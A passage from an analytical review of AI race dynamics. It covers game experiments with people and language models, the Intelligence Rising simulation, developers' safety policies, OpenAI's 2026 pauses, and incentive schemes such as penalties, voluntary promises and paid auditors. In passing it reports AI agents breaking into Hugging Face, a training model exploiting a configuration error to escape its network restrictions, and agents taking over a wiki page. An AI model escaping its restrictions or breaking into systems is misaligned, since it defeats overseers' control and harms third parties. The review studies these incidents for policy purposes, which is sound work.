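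### How people responded to risk

From the second round on, people chose Unsafe 64.0% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, 55.8% when it was 60%, and 56.4% when it was 90%. The researchers had predicted that people would choose Unsafe less often at 90% than at 60%, but found no sign of this.

The theory predicts a much larger change. Among four simple strategies (always Safe, always Unsafe, start Safe and then copy the rival, and start Unsafe and then copy the rival), unsafe play is the only equilibrium at 10% and 60%. At 90%, the only equilibrium is to start Safe and then copy the rival. Accordingly, the evolutionary model derived from Han and colleagues' work, at its main setting, predicts Unsafe choices 99.2% of the time at 10%, 98.0% at 60% and 1.9% at 90%.

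The model comes close to people's choices only when its players copy each other almost at random. In the best-fitting version, a player that compares itself with someone earning 10 units more copies that person's strategy about 52% of the time, hardly more often than if both had earned the same. The fit is therefore weak evidence that higher earnings determined how people played.

The difference between the 10% group and the others is also uncertain. It is statistically significant at the 5% level, with p-values between 0.016 and 0.049 depending on the comparison and the rounds included. But the researchers added this group after seeing the earlier results, and 69% of its members were South African, compared with 23% of the 60% group. In a regression that adjusts for nationality, age, sex and risk preference, the effect of the risk level is no longer distinguishable from zero.

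Players' attitudes to risk didn't explain their choices either. Before the race, each player chose one of six coin-flip gambles, ranging from a guaranteed 28 to an even chance of 2 or 70. The correlation between this choice and later unsafe play was −0.015. This fits the theory's focus on incentives, although a single gamble is a rough measure of someone's attitude to risk.

### Did falling behind make people less safe?

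The rival's last move was a better predictor. A player's odds of choosing Unsafe were 2.4 times as high after the rival chose Unsafe as after the rival chose Safe (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 3.0). At that ratio, a player who chose Unsafe half the time after a Safe move would choose it about 70% of the time after an Unsafe one.

That figure may overstate how much people copied their rivals. A player who often chose Unsafe could have led the rival to do the same, so the rival's last move may partly reflect the player's own habits. The researchers' preregistered regression, which gives each pair its own baseline, yields a smaller effect. For a player who had just chosen Safe in a level race, an Unsafe move by the rival multiplied the odds of choosing Unsafe next by 1.3, with an interval of 1.0 to 1.8.

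The effect of falling behind depends on what happened in the previous round. After both players had chosen Safe, each additional step of lead lowered a player's odds of choosing Unsafe by 26% (interval from less than 1% to 45%, p = 0.048). If the analysis leaves out the player's first-round choice, the estimate falls to 21% and is no longer statistically significant.

After choosing Unsafe, by contrast, players who were further ahead were more likely to choose Unsafe again. In a simpler regression that assumes the lead has the same effect after every kind of round, each step of lead also raises the odds of an Unsafe choice, by an estimated 11%, with an interval from a 1% decrease to a 24% increase.

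These results are hard to interpret because every lead in the game came from the players' own choices. Unsafe moves are faster, so careless players tend to end up in front, and winners chose Unsafe 16 percentage points more often than losers. If the experimenters had given one player in each pair a random head start, they could have separated the effect of being ahead from the habits that put a player there.

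The researchers also analysed position and the rival's last move only after their planned tests had found nothing, so both results need a new experiment to confirm them. However, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* reviews earlier contest experiments in which people often took more risk when they were unlikely to win. Those findings offer some independent support for the prediction about followers.

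### Language models in the same game

*Humans Are More Diverse* compares people with seven language models, each playing against a copy of itself. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time. The models ranged from 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano to 83% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 chose Unsafe 22% of the time, and Claude Opus 5 did so 33% of the time.

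The next table shows how often players chose Unsafe at each level of maximum risk. The figures for people leave out the first round, and each figure for a language model comes from ten races.

| | 10% risk | 60% risk | 90% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolutionary model's prediction | 99.2% | 98.0% | 1.9% |
| People | 64.0% | 55.8% | 56.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100.0% | 80.1% | 69.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100.0% | 72.3% | 53.9% |
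| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 83.8% | 70.8% | 62.6% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 57.7% | 49.6% | 56.7% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12.3% | 15.1% | 14.5% |

The three Gemini models chose Unsafe less often as the risk rose, but the drop at 90% was much smaller than predicted. Claude Opus 5, by contrast, nearly always chose Unsafe at 10% and almost never at 90%. It chose Unsafe 33% of the time overall, which suggests that it also mostly chose Safe at 60%, where the theory predicts unsafe play. At 60%, two players that always choose Safe earn 59 each, compared with 27 each for two that always choose Unsafe. A model playing a copy of itself may reach the better outcome because both copies choose alike.

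Players with similar averages can behave differently. GPT-5.4-nano chose Unsafe about as often as people did, but the rival's last move had 7% of the weight in a statistical model that predicted its choices, compared with 48% for people. The figure for Claude Sonnet 5 was 51%, even though it chose Unsafe much less often than people did. People also varied much more among themselves. When the researchers grouped similar sequences of moves, they found 11 patterns, and people appeared in all of them. All of Claude Opus 5's games and 93% of Claude Sonnet 5's fell into two.

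It is unclear how well the seven models understood the game. The main comprehension test used a different, fairly small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but worked out the next state of the race only 22% of the time and expected payoffs 17% of the time. A separate test kept the same rules but changed the story and replaced the words "Safe" and "Unsafe" with letters. Rates of unsafe play differed by up to 34 percentage points between versions.

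Instructions had an even larger effect. The researchers described each company's executive as more or less willing to take risks, on a six-level scale. Moving from the lowest level to the highest raised the rate of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. How often a language model chooses Unsafe in this game is therefore weak evidence of what it would do under another prompt, and even weaker evidence of how a company would behave.

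### Races with three to five companies

The researchers also ran larger races with GPT-5-nano and GPT-5.4-nano. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16% of the time with three companies, 27% with four and 22% with five. GPT-5.4-nano chose it between 84% and 87% of the time. In Han and colleagues' model, adding developers makes testing less likely to spread, but neither language model chose Unsafe steadily more often as companies were added.

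This is a poor test of the prediction, because adding companies also changed the payoffs. The companies divide a fixed benefit each round, so if everyone chooses Safe, each company earns 1 in a race of two but loses 0.2 in a race of five. The larger races also used longer prompts, and there were only ten races for each combination of model, group size and risk level.

With no instruction about risk, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 20% of the time when it was in the lead and 33% when it was last, which fits the prediction that followers take more risk. But when the prompt described an executive who liked risk, it chose Unsafe more often in the lead (63%) than in last place (50%). The researchers suspect the same problem as in the human data, which is that a player that often chooses Unsafe is more likely to be in front. Position made almost no difference to how often GPT-5.4-nano chose Unsafe.

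### From players to companies

Many of the main predictions about unequal developers remain untested. In both experiments, all players started level and moved at the same speed if they made the same choice, so nobody had an advantage in compute or staff. A setback hurt only the player that suffered it, whereas most race models assume a disaster that everyone shares. The prize was always 100, and players could see their rivals' progress and previous moves. The human experiment also had no group that played without a rival, so it can't show that competition itself made anyone less safe.

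Winning was worth only £2, and people may gamble more freely with £2 than a company would with its future. If players maximise their expected earnings, the small stakes don't change the equilibria, because multiplying every payoff by a million leaves the best choices the same. A setback was also much milder than the disasters in the theory, since players kept their fixed fee and nobody outside the game was harmed.

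Each person decided alone, with a two-minute limit. A company has managers, engineers and lawyers who may disagree about whether to run a test, and it can negotiate with rivals or regulators. The wording may also have affected people's choices. The instructions described a race for "technological supremacy" without mentioning AI, and labelled the two choices "SAFE" and "UNSAFE". Some people may have avoided Unsafe because of its name, while others may have focused on winning because the task was called a race. The experimenters didn't test other wording with people.

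People hardly reacted when the maximum risk rose from 60% to 90%, even though they could see the exact risk and payoffs. If developers respond as weakly, a race could remain dangerous even when the risk is well above the level at which, in theory, they should start testing. But a company that could lose everything might study the risk much more carefully than someone playing for £2.

### Intelligence Rising

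Simulation games put groups of people in charge of companies and governments. These groups are more like real organisations, but the games are harder to control. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 sessions of the game Intelligence Rising, held between September 2020 and July 2024. Two teams play states and two play technology companies. Each turn, a team divides its research effort between projects and chooses up to two other actions, some of which it can keep secret. The game ends around the arrival of AI that transforms society as much as farming or the steam engine did. A dice roll helps decide whether a deployed system is safe.

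Companies in the game often stressed safety to governments while giving it low priority themselves. Companies trying to finish first either ignored safety work until the end or tried to get others to pay for it. The facilitators offered almost every team that was about to deploy the most advanced AI a chance to delay for safety. No team accepted, although many players were working in AI development or governance, or training to do so.

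This fits the prediction that developers skip safety work near the end of a close race. Unlike the two experiments, the game includes unequal resources and disasters that affect everyone. But the researchers didn't vary these features systematically, so the sessions can't show how the size of a lead changes behaviour. Players also knew that the game was about to end and that a disaster would be fictional.

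The findings rely on the memories of three facilitators, who also helped design the game and wrote the paper. They had completed record forms for only 17 of the 43 sessions, and they say most patterns happened "often" or "usually" instead of giving counts. They also had to judge the results of many actions themselves, which could have pushed the story towards outcomes they already expected.

Some events in the game don't appear in most race models. Several teams often reached the most advanced AI in the same final turn, so there was no single winner. In quite a few sessions, the runner-up attacked the leader, often by hacking, to stop it from finishing. In most race models, a follower can only speed up, slow down or quit. If it can also sabotage the leader, the leader has a reason to hurry even when its lead would otherwise be long enough for testing.

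## Do real AI developers behave as predicted?

Two AI developers have published rules on when competition may change their safety work, and these rules resemble conditions in the race models. It is harder to tell whether developers act as the models predict, because they disclose little about how long they test, and the incidents that preceded OpenAI's pauses in 2026 could by themselves explain the pauses.

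### Anthropic's rule for when it is ahead

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. In version 3.0, in force from 24 February 2026, Anthropic promises to delay development and deployment if it has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The delay lasts until Anthropic can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until "we no longer believe we have a significant lead". A highly capable model is roughly one that could fit two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year.

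Anthropic's rule is close to a lead threshold, but it requires a shorter delay than Armstrong and colleagues' model predicts. Suppose that a full set of tests takes ten months, Anthropic is eight months ahead, and enmity is 1. The front-runner in the model would use its whole lead for eight months of tests. Anthropic's rule doesn't define "significant" with a number, but if only leads above three months counted, it would require a delay of just five months, which would reduce the lead to three.

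The rule also treats uncertainty differently from the model. In the model, a strong developer that can't see its rivals' capabilities assumes it is probably ahead, so it tests. Anthropic's commitment applies only if there is clear evidence that the company is ahead, so it would not bind the company if rivals kept their capabilities secret. Such evidence may be rare, since recent leads have often lasted only weeks.

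Other commitments in the policy cover cases in which rivals are close.

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment | Nearest result in the models |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has a clear lead | Delay until it can show that risk is contained, or until the lead is no longer significant | A front-runner with a large enough lead tests in full |
| All close rivals have strong safety measures | Match or exceed them, with a delay if necessary | A conditional developer tests as long as its rival does |
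| A close rival lacks strong safety measures | None to delay | Evenly matched developers skip tests unless the risk is high |
| A rival has a better safeguard at a similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay | If safety costs no speed, developers have no reason to skip it |

The third row is the situation that most race models describe. Having no commitment there does not imply a plan to race. In April 2026, Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks a pause is appropriate. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from July 2026, keeps the rule about leads and adds that the company "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases.

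One reason Anthropic gives for the new rules is that if one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". This resembles Armstrong and colleagues' model, in which the runner-up determines how safe the winner can be. But Anthropic also notes that this situation has not yet arisen. The policy therefore shows that a leading developer expects competition to work roughly as the models describe, but it is not evidence that competition works that way.

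Anthropic adds that responsible developers who fell behind would lose their ability to do safety research. A less careful company could just as easily use this argument to justify staying near the front. The same belief speeds up deployment in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*.

### How much the rule changed

Before version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), Anthropic promised to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund point out that the promise always had an exception. The 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version widened the exception to cover any developer about to pass one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

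According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic changed the starting point of its policy. It used to begin with strong safeguards and could lower them if rivals had weaker ones. It now begins with weaker safeguards for future models and will strengthen them if rivals strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead. It will keep the safeguards already in place whatever rivals do. Williams and Freund thought it unlikely that Anthropic would have paused under the old policy, so the new wording may describe its behaviour more accurately without changing it much.

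On 10 February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached AI R&D-4, the threshold for a model that could do all the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. If it had, Anthropic would have had to explain in detail how it had reduced the risks from misaligned models. The company admitted that ruling the threshold out was becoming harder and more subjective. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy replaced AI R&D-4 with the more demanding "highly capable" threshold.

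A race model would predict that a developer drops an expensive requirement when it is about to apply. Yet Anthropic still published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, and version 3.0 requires a report on overall risk every three to six months, so total safety work may not have fallen. Williams and Freund also point out that under the old thresholds, a developer that had to do expensive safety work once it declared its system dangerous had a reason not to declare it. Race models leave this problem out because they assume each developer knows how dangerous its system is.

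### OpenAI's rule for when a rival cuts safety

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* allows OpenAI to reduce its safeguards if another developer, whether ahead or behind, releases a system with "High" or "Critical" capability without comparable safeguards. "High" means that a system significantly increases existing risks of severe harm, and "Critical" means that it could create a new kind of threat. OpenAI must first confirm what has happened, acknowledge the change publicly, and judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also stay "more protective than the other AI developer". Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to this provision.

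The clause resembles the conditional strategy in Han and colleagues' model, in which a developer copies its rival's last move, except that OpenAI promises to match a rival's cut in safety only partly. That promise suits a developer that is ahead. In Armstrong and colleagues' solution, the leader's safety level exceeds the runner-up's by exactly the size of its lead, so the leader can cut safety and still be the safer of the two. A follower that stayed safer than the leader would fall further behind.

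The condition about overall risk is hard to meet for some dangers. Suppose a rival's system has a 10% chance of causing a disaster, and OpenAI's system would have an independent 5% chance if OpenAI weakened its safeguards. Weakening them would raise the total risk from 10% to 14.5%, which is nearly as much as it would add if the rival's system were safe. But if the danger is a criminal who could use either system, OpenAI's weaker safeguards might add almost no risk, because the criminal could already get help from the rival's. The condition therefore makes more sense for misuse than for AI systems that cause harm on their own, although the framework's safeguards cover both.

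### How long do developers test?

Shortly before OpenAI published that framework, journalists reported that the company had significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4, according to The Decoder. The direction of this change fits the prediction, because no later model has kept the lead for as long as GPT-4 did.

A shorter review doesn't necessarily mean less testing, though. OpenAI runs both automated evaluations and "deep dives", which can include laboratory studies and work by outside experts. Automation can shorten a review without removing a test. OpenAI also reuses safeguards from earlier releases, and it usually requires no additional safety measures for a smaller model derived from one it has already judged below the High level. A company that released more small updates would therefore have a shorter average review, even if it tested its major models as thoroughly as before.

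Counting rounds of safety testing can give a misleading picture of a developer's effort. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished its latest evaluations three days after its three-month deadline, because its teams were improving their methods for drawing out a model's full abilities. It then extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. According to the changelog in Anthropic's policy, the shorter interval had pushed teams to test often instead of thoroughly. The change halved the frequency of testing, but each round may have become better. Anthropic also admitted that some evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as prompting the model to reason step by step. It didn't attribute any of these shortfalls to competition.

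Some tests are too slow for the current pace of development. Anthropic (2026) describes biology tests that it can run quickly, most of which its models now pass. When a model passes them, the company can no longer argue that the risk is low, but the result doesn't prove that the risk is high. Anthropic supported an extensive laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because such studies take so long that stronger models are available before they end. It introduced the relevant safeguards without waiting for a clear answer. In most race models, a developer has a single safety level and lowers it when it doesn't wait for a test. Anthropic instead replaced part of a slow test with a precaution, and whether that made its AI models less safe depends on how well the precaution works.

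System cards, the documents that developers publish about a model's tests and safeguards, have a date. OpenAI's *Safety* page, for example, dates the system card addendum for GPT-6.1 Terra to 26 October 2026. But measuring the length of testing would also require the date when testing began.

### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

OpenAI slowed its development twice in 2026, while it faced close competition. In August, it paused some training of its latest models. Fortune (2026) reported that the pause was a response to OpenAI's AI agents breaking into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also cites early evidence that its unreleased model Astra might reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* describes the slowdown as targeted and not a freeze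 on development.

OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, that Astra had reached the Critical level of its Preparedness Framework, because with the right tools it could find unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. The framework requires safeguards for a Critical system during development as well as before release. OpenAI therefore had a written reason to tighten its controls that didn't depend on its position in the race.

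The second pause began after 20 September, when a model in training exploited a configuration error to get around its network restrictions and gained limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a report on OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. Eight days after the incident, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. IT之家 reports that OpenAI expects this to slow its releases.

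OpenAI was roughly level with its closest rival, or about a month ahead if Astra's small lead on Epoch AI's index is a fair guide.

### How far the pauses contradict the models

Even in such a close race, an 11-day pause does not contradict the theory, because it is short compared with a lead of just one month. If full testing takes ten months and enmity is 0.5, Armstrong and colleagues' rule allows a leader that is one month ahead to do two months of safety work. The rule allows no safety work only when the race is exactly level.

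In Gan's model, a month's delay reduces a laboratory's expected payoff by 2.75%, so an 11-day pause would reduce it by about 1%. A racing laboratory would accept that pause if it lowered the chance of losing everything by about one percentage point. OpenAI had just seen a model escape its restrictions, so it might easily have estimated the benefit to be that large.

The continuing use of compute for safety is stronger evidence against a simple race to the bottom. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the compute overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. If this applied to all of OpenAI's research compute, and speed grew with the square root of compute, as in Gan's model, a rival with equal compute and no monitoring would be about 1.1 times as fast. OpenAI would need a little over 13 months for work that used to take 12. Over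 a year, it would lose about three times as much time as it did in the 11-day pause.

In Han and colleagues' short race, developers with a speed multiple of 1.1 skip their safety work at any risk below about 70%, so OpenAI's monitoring doesn't fit that model unless OpenAI thinks the risk is above about 70%. It fits the versions with luck better, where developers with the same multiple skip safety work only if the risk is below about 13%. It would also fit if monitoring prevented interruptions that would have delayed OpenAI by more than a month a year, because safety work would then make OpenAI faster overall.

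Incidents largely explain when the pauses happened. This is clearest in September, when the pause directly followed one model's escape. In August, the Hugging Face incident and the evidence about Astra came within weeks of each other, so we can't tell how OpenAI would have responded to either alone. Competition could still have affected how long each pause lasted, since a company with a two-year lead might have stopped for months.

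A pause also may not lead to more testing. OpenAI's September pause stopped evaluations as well as training, and in August the company had warned of growing risks from testing its models internally. In race models, tests only reduce danger, but a developer whose tests could cause an accident might sensibly delay them until it had built a more secure place to run them.

OpenAI resumed releasing new systems within weeks of the September incident. Its safety page shows a document for GPT-6.1 Terra 36 days after the incident and one for GPT-6 Cyber ten days later. This is consistent with competitive pressure, but also with OpenAI having fixed the fault and seeing no reason to wait longer.

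### Why conduct is weak evidence

Most of these cases are hard to use as tests of the models, for the same reason. The models imply that a developer pauses when it sees a risk above its threshold and carries on when it sees a lower one, so either choice can fit unless someone measures the perceived risk separately. An incident makes that measurement harder, because it raises the perceived risk just as the developer is deciding what to do.

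Developers also report their own reasons for pausing. An incident is a better public explanation than being able to pause without losing much, and both might be true. Companies announce pauses but have little reason to mention a test they dropped, so announcements alone would make developers look more careful than they are. In September 2026, Fortune reported evidence that OpenAI had failed to disclose an incident in which another group of its agents took over a German wiki page.

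In November 2026, California sued OpenAI. The state's attorney general described the Hugging Face breach as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, he also accused the company of having a culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. The models predict such a culture in a close race, but these are allegations by one side in a lawsuit. Even if a court accepted them, they wouldn't show that a longer lead would have made OpenAI more careful.

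Comparing 2023, when GPT-4 had a long lead, with 2026, when leads were short, would not by itself show how the size of a lead affects testing. Between those years, models also became more dangerous, companies automated more of their tests, and governments introduced new rules, so any change in testing could have several causes. There are too few leading developers to tell these causes apart.

### What data would test the prediction

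The most useful record would cover each major model from the end of training to release. It would show when each test began and ended, how much staff time and compute it used, and which planned tests the developer shortened or dropped. It would also need the developer's estimates of its lead and of the risk, both written down before testing began.

It matters when a lead is measured, because testing uses it up. Suppose one developer finishes training six months ahead and tests for four months, while another finishes three months ahead and tests for one. Both release with a two-month lead. Someone who measured leads at release would conclude that the size of the lead had no effect on testing, even though the developer with the larger initial lead tested for four times as long.

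A surprise release by a rival would provide a better comparison. It shortens a developer's lead for reasons unrelated to the developer's own tests, so researchers could compare the tests planned the day before the release with the tests the developer actually ran. If competition leads developers to cut testing, they should shorten their test schedules more often after a surprise release than at other times.

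Even then, a few releases wouldn't be enough to detect the effect. Suppose that the length of testing has a standard deviation of 20 days across models, and that a surprise shortens it by 10 days. A study would need about 63 releases with a surprise and 63 without to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. If the surprise shortened testing by 20 days, 16 of each would be enough.

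The results could also help to choose between models. Armstrong and colleagues predict that a leader tests less when its lead shrinks, whereas in the middle region of Fudenberg and Koh's model, a shrinking lead can make the leader more willing to slow down. The data would therefore need to include the perceived danger, which determines whether that region applies, and developers well behind the leader, because the models' predictions differ most for them.

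Some of this information may soon exist. Anthropic's policy requires its risk report to compare its capabilities and safeguards with competitors' if it decides that risk across the industry is high and defends going ahead partly by pointing to the risks from other developers' systems. The report must also explain how the comparison affected Anthropic's assessment. That would be close to a written estimate of its lead, although the public version may leave out sensitive parts.

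OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (16 November 2026) that four outside organisations would work inside the company. ITPro reports that, depending on the evaluation, they can get access to unfinished models, technical documents, monitoring systems and the staff responsible. Apollo Research will look for models that could secretly work against their developers, Goodfire will study models during training, and METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests, which comes closest to checking what the company skipped. None of the four is assigned to record how long tests took or how OpenAI's schedule changed when a rival released a model, but their access could let them find out.

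## Which rules and incentives would make skipping tests less attractive?

A rule can discourage a developer from skipping tests by making skipping less useful for winning or more likely to end in a loss. In the earlier example with a risk threshold of about 17%, skipping added 10 percentage points to a developer's chance of winning. A penalty that halved this gain would lower the threshold to 9%. Inspectors who caught and excluded one in ten developers who skipped tests would lower it to 7%.

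Discounts on compute, common speed rules and windfall sharing also affect whether developers skip tests. Most of the rules below come from extensions of the short race in *To regulate or not*. They are meant to shrink that race's dilemma zone, which covers disaster risks from 33% to 78% when skipping tests makes a developer 1.5 times as fast.

### Slowing unsafe developers

In *Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives*, a developer that tests can penalise a rival that doesn't. The penalty slows the rival for the rest of the race, but imposing it also slows the developer that tests. In practice, a developer might report its rival to regulators or journalists, or refuse to work with it.

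Suppose that the penalty takes the same amount of speed, x, from both developers, and that x is less than s, the speed multiple for skipping tests. The unsafe developer still wins, but it wins later, and a later prize is worth less in this model. If the race takes many rounds, the paper's payoffs imply that developers who test and penalise spread against unsafe ones when the chance of disaster, d, satisfies

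d > 1 − 1/(3s − 2x).

When s is 1.5, the threshold falls from 78% without a penalty to 71% when x is 0.5 and 60% when x is 1. Once x reaches 1.5, neither developer can finish, and the threshold falls to 33%, which removes the dilemma zone. A penalty can therefore help even when it harms the punisher as much as the offender. In most games about cooperation, punishment works only if it harms the punisher much less than the offender.

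A penalty that slows the testing developer less can lead to over-regulation, meaning the suppression of risk-taking that would have been worth it. Suppose the penalty takes 1 from the unsafe developer's speed and only 0.3 from the testing developer's. Their speeds are then 0.5 and 0.7, so the developer that tests wins the race. Testing now spreads at any level of risk, even if skipping the tests is harmless. Yet at a 10% risk, two developers get 0.68 each if both skip their tests, compared with 0.50 each if both test. This comparison counts only the developers' own payoffs.

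Penalties also depend on developers continuing to impose them. Once everyone tests, the population can drift towards developers that never punish, just as it can drift away from the conditional strategy in a long race.

All developers in this model start level, but the penalty for skipping tests could be smaller if one developer had a lead. Suppose a regulator slows only the developer that skips tests. If the developers are level, the penalty must cut an unsafe rival's speed of 1.5 by more than 0.5 to stop it from winning. If the front-runner has enough compute to move at 1.2 while testing, a penalty just above 0.3 is enough.

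### Speeding up safe developers

The paper also considers rewards, where one safe developer helps another by sharing knowledge or staff. If the help adds b to the recipient's speed and takes a from the giver's, developers that give rewards spread against unsafe ones when

d > 1 − (1 + b − a)/(3s).

Rewards go only to rivals that test, so they make a race between two safe developers more valuable but don't help a safe developer facing an unsafe one. With s at 1.5, a reward that adds 1 and costs 0.5 lowers the threshold from 78% to 67%. A reward that costs as much as it adds has no effect.

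In the simulations, rewards don't cause over-regulation because the developers that give them remain rare. A safe developer that accepts rewards but gives none always does better than one that gives them. When the risk is low, the safe developers that replace the givers lose out to unsafe ones, and risk-taking continues.

The same weakness limits rewards in the dilemma zone. There, penalties reduce unsafe play at least as much as rewards do, except when help is both large and efficient, such as help that takes 1.5 from the giver and adds 3 for the receiver. If developers can use either method, those that punish displace those that reward, because the punishers accept help without returning it. The paper recommends rewards when nobody knows how dangerous a technology is, and penalties when the risk is clearly high, as with new aircraft or medical products.

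### Promises with penalties for breaking them

A regulator that knew the risk could penalise skipped tests only where testing was worthwhile. But regulators often learn how dangerous a technology is only after it is widely used and hard to control. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) avoids this problem by letting developers decide whether the penalty applies to them.

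Before a race, each of the two developers can promise to test in every round, and the promise binds only if both make it. If one developer then breaks the promise, either the other developer or an outside institution slows that developer down. A developer that refuses to promise can skip its tests without penalty.

The most important strategy in the model is to promise, test if the rival promises too, and penalise a rival that cheats. If the rival refuses to promise, a developer with this strategy skips its own tests, so the refuser gains no advantage in speed. Leaving aside the small cost of making a promise, this strategy spreads against open refusal when

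1/2 + (1 − d)s/2 > (1 − d)s, which simplifies to d > 1 − 1/s.

That is exactly the risk above which both developers gain by testing. Below it, refusers do better and nobody stops them from taking worthwhile risks. Similarly, in the simulations, open refusers dominate when the risk is low, developers that promise and punish dominate when it is moderate, and most developers test without promising anything when it is very high.

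Developers that promise to test and then skip the tests are a bigger problem than developers that refuse to promise, because they gain speed over a partner that keeps its promise. The table compares the two for s = 1.5.

| Penalty | Without promises, testing spreads above | Promising spreads against refusers above | Promising spreads against cheats above |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | 33% | 78% |
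| Takes 1 from each developer's speed | 60% | 33% | 60% |
| Takes 1 from the offender and 0.3 from the punisher | Any risk | 33% | Any risk |

An efficient penalty for skipping tests causes over-regulation when it applies to every developer, but not when it applies only to those that promised to test. If breaking the promise carries no penalty, as under the White House Accord, skipping tests is as attractive as it was before anyone promised. Han and colleagues suggest that damage to the developer's public reputation could serve as the penalty.

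This strategy resembles Anthropic's policy, which does not commit the company to delay when a close rival lacks strong safety measures. In the model, a developer that fears being left behind finds it attractive to make a promise because it keeps the freedom not to delay in that case.

### Paying auditors to stay alert

Penalties and promises both work only if someone notices skipped tests. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023), in *Both eyes open*, study how a government should pay private auditors to detect them. They build on a 2019 proposal by Clark and Hadfield, in which the government sets safety targets and every AI company must hire a licensed auditor to check that it meets them.

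Each auditor chooses whether to invest in good tools and staff. In the main example, investing costs 1 and lets the auditor catch 60% of unsafe developers, while an auditor that doesn't invest catches none. A developer caught skipping tests must continue at half the safe speed, so a good auditor reduces the expected gain from skipping them. Developers see how good their auditor is before they decide whether to test.

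The government could pay auditors a bounty for each unsafe developer they catch, or it could pay every auditor and take the money back if it finds that the auditor missed unsafe work. Bova and colleagues call these bounty incentives and vigilant incentives. With a payment of 1.2 per developer, auditors earn the following amounts.

| What developers do | Bounty, good auditor | Bounty, poor auditor | Vigilant, good auditor | Vigilant, poor auditor |
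|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test only if the auditor is good | −1.00 | 0 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Always skip tests | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Always test | −1.00 | 0 | 0.20 | 1.20 |

The bounty fails because developers test when they see a good auditor (top row), so the auditor catches no violations, collects nothing and loses its investment. Auditors then stop investing, and developers go back to skipping tests. A bounty might also tempt an auditor to invent or exaggerate violations.

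Under vigilant incentives, a good auditor earns more in the top row because the government pays for deterrence. The payment must satisfy

payment > cost of investing ÷ (1 − q²),

where q is the share of unsafe developers that a poor auditor catches. If q is 0, any payment above 1 is enough, and if q is 30%, the payment must exceed about 1.1.

This scheme isn't completely stable either. In the bottom row, poor auditors earn more because developers are testing, so there are no skipped tests for them to miss. Auditors can therefore become complacent when developers have been safe for a while, and some developers then start skipping tests again.

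The scheme can also cause over-regulation. If a good auditor catches about 60% of unsafe developers, testing spreads at roughly the risk where both developers start to gain from it. A much higher detection rate would suppress test-skipping even when the risk was low. Large payments have a similar effect. Above about 2.8, good auditors would earn more than poor ones even in the middle row, so they would keep penalising developers they couldn't deter.

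Bova and colleagues find that a government regulator with the same detection rate would remove the dilemma zone, but would cause much more over-regulation because it would never stop investing. This is partly why they prefer private auditors, though their scheme still needs a government that can find what the auditors miss.

How much this matters depends on whose losses are counted. Bova and colleagues give an example in which large language models carry a risk of about 50% and skipping safety work makes development about four times as fast. Two developers that skip their tests then get 1.00 each, while two that test get 0.50 each, so requiring tests counts as over-regulation in the model. In this calculation, an earlier prize is again worth more, and harm to anyone outside the race is left out. When Bova and colleagues add large harms to outsiders, over-regulation is no longer an important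 concern. Voluntary promises can't replace the government's targets in that case, because developers consider only their own losses when deciding whether to promise.

The model also assumes that the government controls the payment. LawAI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* reports that, under several US proposals and laws, AI developers would typically select and pay the bodies that certify them. Connecticut has created a pilot for up to five such bodies, whose certificates would help companies in court. If leniency brought a poor auditor an extra 0.5 in fees, the advantage of being a poor auditor would rise from 1 to 1.5, and a government payment of 1.2 would no longer be enough to offset it.

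### Steering the developers with the most rivals

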